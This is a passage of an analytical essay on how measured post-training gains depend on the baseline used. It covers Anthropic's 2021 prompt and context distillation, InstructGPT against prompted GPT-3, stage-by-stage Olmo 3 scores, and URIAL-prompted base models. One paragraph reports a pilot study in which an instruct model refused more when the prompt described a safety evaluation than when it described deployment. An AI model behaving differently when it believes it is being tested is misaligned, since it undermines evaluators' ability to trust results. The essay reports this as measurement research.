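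That result surprised Ganguli and colleagues, given the toxicity findings of 2021. They suggest that fixed sentence openings are less adversarial than determined people, which is plausible. But the reference had also changed, from a bare model to one with a short prompt, and the explicit request for non-toxic text was gone. Any of these changes could have shrunk the effect, and comparing the two studies can't separate their contributions.

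### The alignment tax

Askell and colleagues also tested whether alignment reduces capability. This is simple to measure for a prompt, because one can test the same weights with and without it. On two tests of writing short Python functions, the prompt made small models significantly worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced accuracy at every size.

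Lambada scores changed far more with the version of the dataset than with the addition of the prompt. The official passages are in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation, while other versions have ordinary typography or turn the task into filling in a blank. Testing the model with the prompt on one version and without it on another could therefore produce a large apparent alignment tax or bonus.

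The coding tests contain a smaller mismatch of this kind. With the HHH prompt, the problem appeared as a request to an assistant, whose reply began by claiming that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. In human-written text, code that follows such a claim is more likely to work, so the claim may have helped the larger models even without the 14 conversations.

Later studies measured the tax from RLHF instead of from a prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also from Anthropic, found severe taxes in small models. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF on tests without examples in the prompt, and equally well on tests with them. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) likewise compared a 3-billion-parameter model just before and after RLHF. These taxes aren't interchangeable with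 the one from 2021, because a loss caused by RLHF stays in the weights, whereas deleting a prompt restores the original model.

### Training the prompt into the model

The HHH prompt was so long that it left room for only about 1,500 of the 8,192 tokens in the models' context window. One remedy is to fine-tune the model on the text of the prompt, but this has a different effect from putting the prompt in the input. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has this list in its input predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that text tends to look like counting, but it doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64.

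They therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as the original model behaves with it. The loss is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The KL divergence measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. At each position in the text, it is the sum of p₀ × log(p₀ / p_θ) over all possible next tokens, and it is zero when the two models agree completely. In the counting example, the distilled model would learn to expect 64 at the start.

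The team ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model over a mixture of pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions. For each position, they stored the 50 most likely next tokens with their probabilities and grouped all other tokens into one category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities. A small distilled model therefore learned from a much larger model as well as from the prompt, so comparing it with a prompted model of its own size does not isolate the effect of distillation. The comparison is fair at 52 billion parameters, where the teacher and student start from the same weights.

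Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many of the automatic tests, but contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation loses something, and it may be even weaker than they suggest. If they had divided the 6,000 comparisons evenly among the 14 pairs of models, each pair would have had about 430. The margin of error would then be roughly 5 points either way, which is larger than the 3-point difference between 53% and an even split.

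Anthropic started its earlier RLHF runs from context-distilled models, but it started the runs for *Constitutional AI* (2022) directly from pretrained ones, because reinforcement learning improved the models so much more than distillation did that distilling them first brought little visible benefit.

Other researchers used context distillation as a baseline, sometimes in a different form. *RLCD* (2023), which proposes a way to create preference data from contrasting prompts, compares its method with a version of context distillation that applies ordinary SFT to responses written under a favourable prompt, without matching the probabilities of other possible tokens. When a 7-billion-parameter model generated the training data, human raters scored the two methods about equally for harmlessness (4.51 for RLCD and 4.49 for the baseline), but scored RLCD higher for helpfulness on a separate set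 of requests (5.73 and 3.27). If the comparison had covered only harmlessness, RLCD would have seemed to add nothing to the baseline, which requires less computation.

Recent work mostly treats context distillation as a method to improve. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) names safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for it. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the student on its own responses instead of existing text. It also reverses the direction of the KL divergence, which penalises the student for choosing tokens to which the prompted teacher assigns low probability.

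*When Context Returns* (2026) checks distilled models by giving them their prompt back. If a model has fully absorbed the prompt in training, restoring it should change nothing. In 8 of 14 set-ups, covering system prompts, text games and maths, restoring it lowered accuracy. Comparing a distilled model's scores with the prompted model's is therefore not enough, because the two can match on average even if the distilled model performs worse when given the instructions it was meant to absorb.

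### The prompt as a baseline in 2025

Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to produce fully aligned models. A prompt may only get a model to imitate a blend of its training data, so it can't be relied on to make the model better than the examples in that data. They wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, but a base model may sound honest and still falsely imply that it can book a flight. They also warned that prompts designed for base models might not work as well once developers train those models in other ways.

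Wen, Ankner and colleagues reused Anthropic's 2021 prompt as a baseline in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They developed a method in which a base model labels its own training examples by searching for a set of labels that predict one another well and don't contradict each other. They tested the method on judging whether answers from TruthfulQA are true, whether solutions to maths problems are correct, and which of two responses is more helpful and harmless.

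The baseline without examples used a prompt that Wen and colleagues credit to the 2021 paper, and it was often no better than guessing on all three tasks. Fine-tuning on the model's own labels reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA and 77.0% on the maths task, close to the 92.0% and 78.1% from training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues call the prompt "highly optimized", which is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper's account of writing it ad hoc. The prompt was meant to turn a base model into a conversational assistant, whereas these tasks require a verdict of true or false, so beating it here is weaker evidence for the method than beating it in conversation would be.

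In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later tried simpler methods on the same datasets. They report that adding a few examples with random labels recovers 53–93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, but the examples can still show the model what the task looks like. This suggests that much of the gap came from the base model failing to identify the task.

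They also noticed a stray space at the end of the original prompt format. The Llama models used in these experiments usually attach a space to the beginning of the next word, so when the prompt already ends in a space, they tend to predict a number. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples and more when it had randomly labelled ones.

On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without examples, compared with the roughly 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported. With many correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the two groups' figures were about 78% and 80%, respectively. Shrivastava and colleagues are not sure why their figures differ from the earlier ones, and their prompt may not be the one from 2021. With the stronger baseline, a new method has a gap of about 3 points to close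 instead of 15.

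## InstructGPT against three versions of GPT-3

In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported the effects of RLHF on GPT-3, a base model. They compared the resulting model, InstructGPT, with GPT-3 on its own, GPT-3 given a prompt containing examples, and an SFT version of GPT-3. The models are now obsolete, but the paper is still a useful example because the size and sometimes the direction of the change depend on which version of GPT-3 is the baseline.

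### The models and the judges

About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT, ranked outputs to train the reward model, and judged the finished models. Reward model training used rankings on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts. Most of these prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The test prompts came from other customers, so InstructGPT couldn't benefit from training on the same customers' earlier requests.

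Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. In most tests, labellers compared a model's output with that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The team chose this model as the common baseline because its performance was near the middle. This fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' later finding that mid-ranked baselines give the most reliable rankings.

The SFT model is not a matched control for reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a different model. The SFT model went through the example answers 16 times, while InstructGPT's starting model went through them twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. InstructGPT also continued to receive pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Its 73.4% win rate against the SFT model reflects these differences as well as reinforcement learning.

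### How much of the advantage a prompt provides

According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but were hard to elicit by prompting. Like other base models, bare GPT-3 often continued a request instead of answering it.

If GPT-3 already has the abilities, a good prompt should recover some of the benefit of training. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by putting a few-shot prefix, containing examples of the desired behaviour, before each customer's request. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons when GPT-3 had no prefix, and in 71 ± 4% when it had one.

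The Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a single strength, turns these two win rates into an estimate of what the prefix is worth:

- InstructGPT over bare GPT-3: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73
- InstructGPT over prompted GPT-3: ln(0.71 / 0.29) = 0.90
- Prompted GPT-3 over bare GPT-3: 1.73 − 0.90 = 0.84 (before rounding)

The prefix therefore accounts for 48% of InstructGPT's advantage in log-odds. A log-odds difference of 0.84 corresponds to odds of 2.3 to 1, so prompted GPT-3 should beat bare GPT-3 about 70% of the time. If the errors in the two win rates are independent, the interval is about 63% to 76% for this prediction and about 35% to 62% for the prefix's share of the advantage.

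"Nearly half" also depends on the scale. An 85% win rate is 35 points above an even split, and the prefix removes 14 of those points, or 40%.

Ouyang and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between prompted and bare GPT-3, so the 70% remains a prediction. They report that bare GPT-3 performed worst and that the prefix, SFT and reinforcement learning each brought a significant further improvement. This matches the predicted direction, but other results in the paper fit the Bradley-Terry model less well.

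Ouyang and colleagues rank the SFT model above prompted GPT-3, but InstructGPT's win rates suggest the reverse. Its 73.4% win rate against the SFT model corresponds to log-odds of 1.01, slightly more than the 0.90 against prompted GPT-3. Prompted GPT-3 should therefore be a little stronger than the SFT model and beat it 53% of the time. The errors are large enough to allow a small SFT advantage, but not a large one.

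The paper also has two cases where a prediction can be checked directly. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with written instructions, and compared the resulting models with the SFT model and InstructGPT.

| Model | Win rate against SFT | Predicted win rate for InstructGPT | Observed win rate for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 26.8% | 88% | 79 ± 4% |
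| FLAN | 29.8% | 87% | 78 ± 4% |

Both predictions are about nine points too high. This may be because labellers make mistakes or have different tastes. Any two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, so even a much better model loses some comparisons, and wide gaps look narrower than they are. In that case, 85% understates the gap between InstructGPT and bare GPT-3, and the prefix helps more than the calculation suggests. Alternatively, something about the SFT model's outputs may make it unreliable to chain comparisons through that model. That would not affect the 70%, which was calculated without the SFT model.

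The estimate assumes that labellers judged both comparisons the same way on a similar mix of requests. It also doesn't separate InstructGPT's behaviour into parts due to prompting and training. The prefix might help most with requests that bare GPT-3 doesn't treat as requests, while training also improves the answers that GPT-3 already gave.

### How strong the prompted reference was

The prefix came from a small competition. Two authors each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3, and each submitted his two best prefixes. The winning prefix was the one for which the reward model gave GPT-3's responses the highest average score on a set of validation prompts.

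Choosing the prefix with the reward model was reasonable, because the model rewarded the qualities on which labellers would later judge the outputs. A prefix chosen by the authors' own taste would probably have been a weaker baseline. The same reward model was also used to select the final SFT, FLAN and T0 models.

But the search for a prefix took only two hours and covered four candidates, far less effort than went into InstructGPT. For the 175-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about twelve times as much as SFT, and the team compared learning rates, batch sizes and starting models. One prefix also had to serve every kind of request, from brainstorming to classification, whereas someone with a particular task could write examples for it. The 71% is therefore an upper estimate of InstructGPT's lead over a well-prompted GPT-3. It supports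 the claim that training beat the prompt an expert could find in an hour, which was useful for OpenAI's customers to know. Showing that prompting could hardly have elicited these abilities would require a longer search.

The abstract also reports that labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When GPT-3 is used without the prefix, this preference partly shows that a small model that answers is more useful than a large one that doesn't. The comparison is more informative when GPT-3 has the prefix, and Ouyang and colleagues report that the result holds there too.

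### Whose prompts the test used

The customers in the main test had written their prompts for an earlier InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on example answers. They probably tended to phrase requests in ways that had worked with that model. A typical prompt is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Someone used to GPT-3 would be more likely to write "Baby name ideas for a boy:", list two numbered names, and leave the third line blank.

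Ouyang and colleagues worried that the first kind of prompt put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they also tested the models on prompts that customers had submitted to GPT-3. They left out the prefix because these customers had already designed their prompts for a base model. The results didn't change significantly, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

I find this test more convincing than the one with the prefix, because the prompts for GPT-3 were written by many customers who wanted good answers and knew their own tasks. "Bare" GPT-3 was therefore a prompted base model in this test.

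The labellers could have been another source of bias, because InstructGPT learned from their preferences and they then judged it. A separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But this group came from the same contracting companies and followed instructions from the same researchers, so the result doesn't show that other people would agree.

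The source of the prompts also matters for the FLAN and T0 results. About 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering, which the public datasets cover much better. The SFT model beat the T0 model in about 73% of comparisons and the FLAN model in about 70%, although it was trained on about 13,000 prompts and each of the others on almost 900,000 examples. All three started from the same GPT-3 and used supervised training, so the comparison is mainly between their training data. The ranking might well be different on a test of classification tasks.

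FLAN and T0, both "instruction-tuned" models, are also references for InstructGPT. On a scale from 1 to 7, labellers rated them on a par with prompted GPT-3 and below the SFT model. A paper that compared its method with a FLAN-style instruct model would therefore have a reference about as strong as a base model with a good prefix.

### Different references for different claims

Win rates cover overall quality. For more specific claims, the team counted particular faults or ran automatic tests, and here the SFT model can change the conclusion. In closed-domain tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the information in the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The table in OpenAI's post gives a similar figure for GPT-3 and a somewhat lower one for InstructGPT, and adds the SFT model:

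| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

InstructGPT made up facts less than half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the SFT model. The first comparison covers all of post-training, while the second suggests that something after the SFT stage undid part of the improvement. One possible cause is that labellers prioritised helpfulness when they ranked outputs for training, and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. SFT outputs may also have been shorter, with less room for invented details.

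The SFT model achieved 6.9 points of InstructGPT's 9.1-point improvement in appropriateness. It achieved none of the improvement on TruthfulQA, so that gain comes from whatever distinguishes InstructGPT from the SFT model.

The TruthfulQA results also depend heavily on the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues tried prompts with six example questions and answers, with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and with both. With the examples alone, 68.9% of the largest InstructGPT model's answers were true and informative, compared with 25.1% for GPT-3. With the instruction alone, the figures were 49.4% and 22.6%, and with both they were 31.5% and 24.2%. InstructGPT's advantage shrinks from 44 points to 27 and then to 7, while GPT-3's score barely changes. The instruction made InstructGPT more cautious, and cautious answers don't count as informative.

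These scores are automatic, and in the acknowledgements the InstructGPT team thanks two of TruthfulQA's designers for pointing out that such scores overstated the model's gains. Human evaluations showed an improvement that the team calls small but significant.

Toxicity shows the effect of the prompt even more clearly. The paper's summary claims about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 "when prompted to be respectful", and the condition is essential. The team gave the models the beginnings of sentences, sometimes preceded by a request to continue in a polite, respectful and unbiased manner, or in maximally biased and offensive language. An automatic detector then scored the continuations. The average scores for the largest models were:

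| Request | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT | InstructGPT relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 | +1% |
| Respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 | −16% |
| Offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 | +40% |

InstructGPT is no less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt doesn't ask for respectful output, and human ratings of outputs for 1,729 prompts confirm this. These results therefore don't support the claim that InstructGPT is less toxic by default. The training seems to have made the model better at doing what the prompt asks, whether or not the prompt asks for something good.

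The respectful request did not reduce GPT-3's toxicity score, which was 0.231 without it and 0.233 with it. But the request was a single instruction, with no examples of a respectful continuation. Askell and colleagues had already reduced a base model's toxicity with a much longer prompt, so this version of GPT-3 is probably a weak example of a prompted base model. If adding a few examples to the prompt could lower GPT-3's score as much, InstructGPT's 16% lower score would be harder to interpret as a benefit of training.

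On respectful requests, InstructGPT is barely less toxic than the SFT model (0.196 against 0.199). Human raters found the SFT model the least toxic but also liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate ones. An empty reply is never toxic, so toxicity scores should be read alongside a measure of text quality.

Current models are similarly sensitive to the prompt. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base and instruct models on the same 20 items under three framings. The instruct model refused more often than the base model by 33.6 points when the prompt described an internal safety evaluation, 18.6 points when it described real deployment, and 21.8 points when the wording was neutral. The study is a small pilot, but testing only the safety-evaluation framing would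 have shown an effect almost twice as large as testing only the deployment framing.

The prompt also affects how much capability the models appear to lose in training. On DROP, the reading test, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5 without examples in the prompt, the SFT model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2. InstructGPT scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 but only 0.6 below the SFT model, which suggests that reinforcement learning was not the main cause of the loss. With examples in the prompt, the scores were 35.3, 35.9 and 33.3, so InstructGPT was only 2 points below GPT-3.

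### Scores for every stage

Some developers of open models now publish a score for each stage of post-training, which lets readers choose their own reference. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a four-stage recipe for post-training existing base models, has separate columns for the SFT, DPO and final versions of its 70-billion-parameter model. Ettinger and colleagues do the same for Olmo 3. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, their results include:

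| Test | SFT | DPO | Final, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
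| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

Every result shown improved from the first column to the last. The 7.4-point gain in programming came almost entirely from DPO, while the gain on IFEval came from reinforcement learning, after DPO had lowered the score by 2 points. Across all 17 tests in the full table, DPO raised 11 scores and lowered 6, and reinforcement learning raised 13 and lowered 4.

Some of these changes may be noise. Each score is the average of three runs, and given the variation between runs that Ettinger and colleagues measured on GPQA, the difference between two such averages has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The GPQA rise of 2.8 points and fall of 2.4 are therefore both near the limit of what the test can detect. MMLU scores vary much less, and their 3-point rise in the last stage is clearly larger than the noise. The team also used its evaluation suite to choose between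 candidate checkpoints, which may slightly inflate the scores of the chosen ones.

Each column differs from the previous one in both training method and data, so comparing them can't by itself show which of the two mattered. Ettinger and colleagues provide a further comparison for DPO. The preferred responses came from a larger model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much weaker model in the same family. When they instead used SFT to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, Olmo's performance got worse. The gains from DPO are therefore unlikely to come from extra exposure to good answers, and probably depend on the contrast with bad ones.

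A training stage's effect also depends on the stages before it. Ettinger and colleagues released other models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The model trained to follow instructions had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 10.3%, and the one trained on general tasks had the highest, at 55.7%. The base model's share was 39.0%. The last column of the Think table can't be used to predict these results, because it describes reinforcement learning on a model that had already been through SFT and DPO.

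The table has no column for the base model, which Ettinger and colleagues evaluate with a separate set of tests. It therefore can't show how much SFT contributed. Latif and colleagues fill this gap for safety by running the same tests on the base model and the later checkpoints:

| Unsafe answers | Base | Instruct, after SFT | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
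| AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |

On AILuminate, another set of harmful requests, the final instruct model gives 72% fewer unsafe answers than the base model but about twice as many as the SFT checkpoint. Similarly, InstructGPT made up facts less often than base GPT-3 but more often than the SFT model. The rise on SORRY-Bench could be chance, because it is under one point and each request was answered only once. The base model's rates may understate the harmful help it could give, since it gives none when it goes off topic.

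Latif and colleagues found that DPO made unsafe answers more common in both the Instruct and the Think models. But Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO made the Think model safer, as measured by their own safety score. The two teams used different requests and judges, so the sign of an effect can depend on the test even when the pair of checkpoints is the same.

The scores in a base column would still depend on which checkpoint served as the base. *How2Everything* (2026) measures how well models write step-by-step instructions for everyday procedures. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 1.59 after pretraining, 6.39 after midtraining and 5.96 after post-training. Post-training therefore looks like a large improvement over the pretrained checkpoint but a slight decline from the midtrained one.

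Scores from each training stage can also narrow down where a weakness came from. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests whether Olmo 3 models distinguish sound sources from flawed ones. Their sensitivity to incoherent descriptions of methods was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.53 and then 0.61 after two rounds of reinforcement learning. Their sensitivity to fabricated statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 throughout. The SFT model was already insensitive to fabricated statistics, so neither DPO nor reinforcement learning can have introduced that weakness. Determining whether SFT introduced it would require a score for the base model.

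## Prompted base models against official chat models

Two people who each spend an hour searching, as at OpenAI in 2022, are unlikely to find the best prompt for a base model. Han (2023) searched more systematically in *In-Context Alignment*, using the 13-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2. For each test request, a search program picked about nine similar requests from a collection of 9,716 and put them in the prompt, with answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 then compared the responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI instruct model. The base model won 11.4% of comparisons without examples and 78.4% with them, while Llama 2's official chat version won 84.1%. The examples closed 92% of the gap between the base model and the chat version, while randomly chosen examples from the same collection closed 71%.

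### URIAL

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, December 2023) reported that two base models with a fixed prompt scored higher than their official chat versions. The prompt, called URIAL, is about 670 words long, a seventh of the length of Anthropic's 2021 prompt. It opens with instructions for a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, adapted from the system prompt of Llama 2's chat model. Three example requests with answers follow, about torturing a friend who stole money, getting a suspect to confess without violating their rights, and types of renewable energy. The answer about torture is a refusal that suggests talking to someone or going to the police. The other two answers each contain a greeting and a numbered list, with a topic and details for each item.

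Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 rated the ordinary answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to harmful requests for safety. The averages of the six ratings were:

| Base model | Minimal template | URIAL | Official chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
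| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples made a large difference. For Llama-2-7B, a few plainly written examples closed 18% of the gap between the minimal template and the chat model. Examples retrieved to suit each request, as in Han's method, closed 52%, and URIAL closed 91%.

Safety makes up a sixth of the average rating and accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap between the prompted Llama-2-7B and its official chat version. The prompted model averaged 4.34 on the other five ratings and the chat model 4.36, but on safety they scored 4.29 and 5.00. A longer prompt with eight examples raised the prompted model's safety score to 4.97 but lowered every other rating. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, and expect that coding, maths and agent tasks may still need training.

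### What the shared tokens can show

URIAL grew out of an analysis of how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. Lin and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the chat model's answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Lower-ranked tokens often concerned style or safety, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". In an example about dog breeds, most tokens in the answer "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size were also the base model's first choices.

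This is good evidence that the base model already contained the facts and could produce them in the right context. It doesn't show that the base model would have given the same answer on its own, because at every position it was continuing the chat model's text. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of being the base model's first choice, the two models would agree on all of the first ten tokens only 8% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since Lin and colleagues found that the models differed most at the start of an answer.

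A few tokens can also determine the content of the rest of an answer. Suppose a chat model begins its reply to a request for malware with "I cannot", where the base model would have begun with "Sure". Given the chat model's opening, the base model may predict every remaining token of the refusal. The two models could then agree at 99 of 100 positions, even though one would have refused and the other complied. Similarly, one wrong digit early in a calculation can make the result wrong.

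The 77.7% agreement rate needs a reference point, because much of any English text is easy to predict. Each of the three pairs of models in the analysis is a base model and its tuned version. Two separately trained base models would also agree on many tokens, and their agreement rate would show how much of the 77.7% comes from ordinary grammar and common phrases. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites the token analysis as evidence that SFT mostly changes style and preserves the representation of meaning. The token analysis measured only the ranking of next tokens, so the claim about representations needs other evidence.

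### A different benchmark

In May 2024, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared more models on MT-Bench, an established test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. Their results include:

| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: official | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: official |
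|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first answers, URIAL beats the official model only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same two base models for which Lin and colleagues had reported a win. Most of the URIAL scores in the table come from Lin and colleagues' code repository. The two papers therefore have consistent results for the models they share, at least on single questions. Their conclusions differ mainly because Zhao and colleagues added follow-up questions and stronger chat models.

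For the largest models, most of the gap comes from follow-up questions. OpenAI gave Zhao and colleagues access to the base version of GPT-4, which averaged 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for the chat version of March 2023. The base model was 1.00 points behind on first questions and 3.99 behind on follow-ups, so follow-ups account for 80% of the difference. Lin and colleagues had used a case study, not scores, to support the claim that URIAL can handle longer conversations.

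Zhao and colleagues suspected that URIAL did poorly on follow-up questions because its examples all end after one answer. They extended the examples with follow-up questions, and in some versions added more two-turn examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score over both turns was 5.71 without examples, 6.13 with the original URIAL and 6.97 with the best two-turn prompt, against 8.00 for the instruct model. The original URIAL therefore closed 18% of the gap to the instruct model, and the best two-turn prompt closed 55%. This suggests that the prompt caused some of the failure on follow-ups, but a substantial gap remained.

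The quality of the official model matters just as much. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which Lin and colleagues describe as trained only by SFT, was a weak point of comparison. Its successor scored 0.75 points higher on first answers, while the newer base model with URIAL scored 0.50 points lower than the older one. Within one model family, prompting therefore went from a 0.18-point lead to a 1.07-point deficit. When a prompted base model matches its chat model, the result may reflect the developer's recipe more than what post-training can do.

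Lin and colleagues' benchmark is also poor at separating strong models. On its scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-70B with URIAL scores only 0.05 points below the March 2023 version of GPT-4, while on MT-Bench's scale from 1 to 10 the two are 1.88 points apart. Friendly openings and numbered lists easily raise ratings for engagement and clarity, and many of the scores are close to the maximum. A lead of 0.07 points near the top of such a scale is little evidence that a prompted model is as capable as a chat model.

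### Sampling settings and more examples

URIAL's evaluation also used a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty, which suit base models. With these settings, Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At other temperatures, the unprompted base model often did much worse, while the instruct model's score barely changed. The measured benefit of a prompt or of training therefore depends on the temperature, and a test at temperature 0 will miss the robustness to temperature that training provides.

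Zhao and colleagues also tried adding more examples to the prompt, using about 50 at once with Mistral and over 200 with Llama. They took the examples from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 requests and answers generated with a strong chat model. Scores on first answers stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, and scores on follow-ups fell.

Searching for good examples worked better. The team tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, kept a good one, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score on first answers rose from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for its instruct model. But the search used MT-Bench's own questions, so part of this gain may come from fitting the examples to the test. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which the search didn't use, the same prompt raised the win rate from 7.28% to 8.19%.

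Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and SFT using the same SkillMix examples, which is fairer than comparing a prompted base model with an official chat model. On first answers, prompting Llama-3.1-8B worked better than SFT with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompted result. For Mistral, the two methods were about equal up to 50 examples, and SFT was better beyond that. SFT was clearly better on follow-ups for both models, even though its training examples had only one turn. When data is scarce, prompting can therefore be as good as training for single questions, but training seems to carry over better to longer conversations.

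### Post-training that comes in through the prompt

Much of URIAL's benefit comes from the form of its example answers. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the three requests and kept only the answers, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94, almost the same as the 6.99 it scored with both. With only the requests, it scored 5.90, below the 6.52 it scored without any examples. Leaving out the general instructions made no clear difference.

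Lin and colleagues modelled that form on ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose answers people tend to like. They presume that such models favour lists because OpenAI trained a reward model on a lot of human feedback. In a few hundred words, URIAL's prompt conveys some of what the models learned from that feedback. Han's examples do so more directly, since GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the answers. These experiments show that a base model can adopt an aligned model's way of answering without changing its weights, but not that anyone could have found that way of answering without first post-training some model. Anthropic's 2021 prompt is a cleaner test of that question because it predates such chat models.

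*RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of style by having GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 20 examples that had already proved useful in prompts for ordinary requests. The original examples raised an untuned model's average rating by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The rewritten ones, with answers that were longer, warmer and structured as an introduction, a list and a summary, raised it by 1.02 points. GPT-4o was also the judge, so it may have been rewarding its own style, a bias that Hua and colleagues acknowledge.

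They then searched for good sets of three rewritten examples, with and without a refusal. On Lin and colleagues' benchmark, Mistral-7B scored 4.60 with the best set and 4.50 with URIAL. Llama-2-7B scored almost the same with both prompts (4.16 and 4.15), and OLMo-7B scored slightly higher with URIAL. A set without a refusal example did best on ordinary requests, but it lowered Mistral's safety rating from 4.89 to 4.13. That set also made Mistral's AlpacaEval answers 41% longer than URIAL did, so part of the gain could be due to a judge's preference for longer answers.

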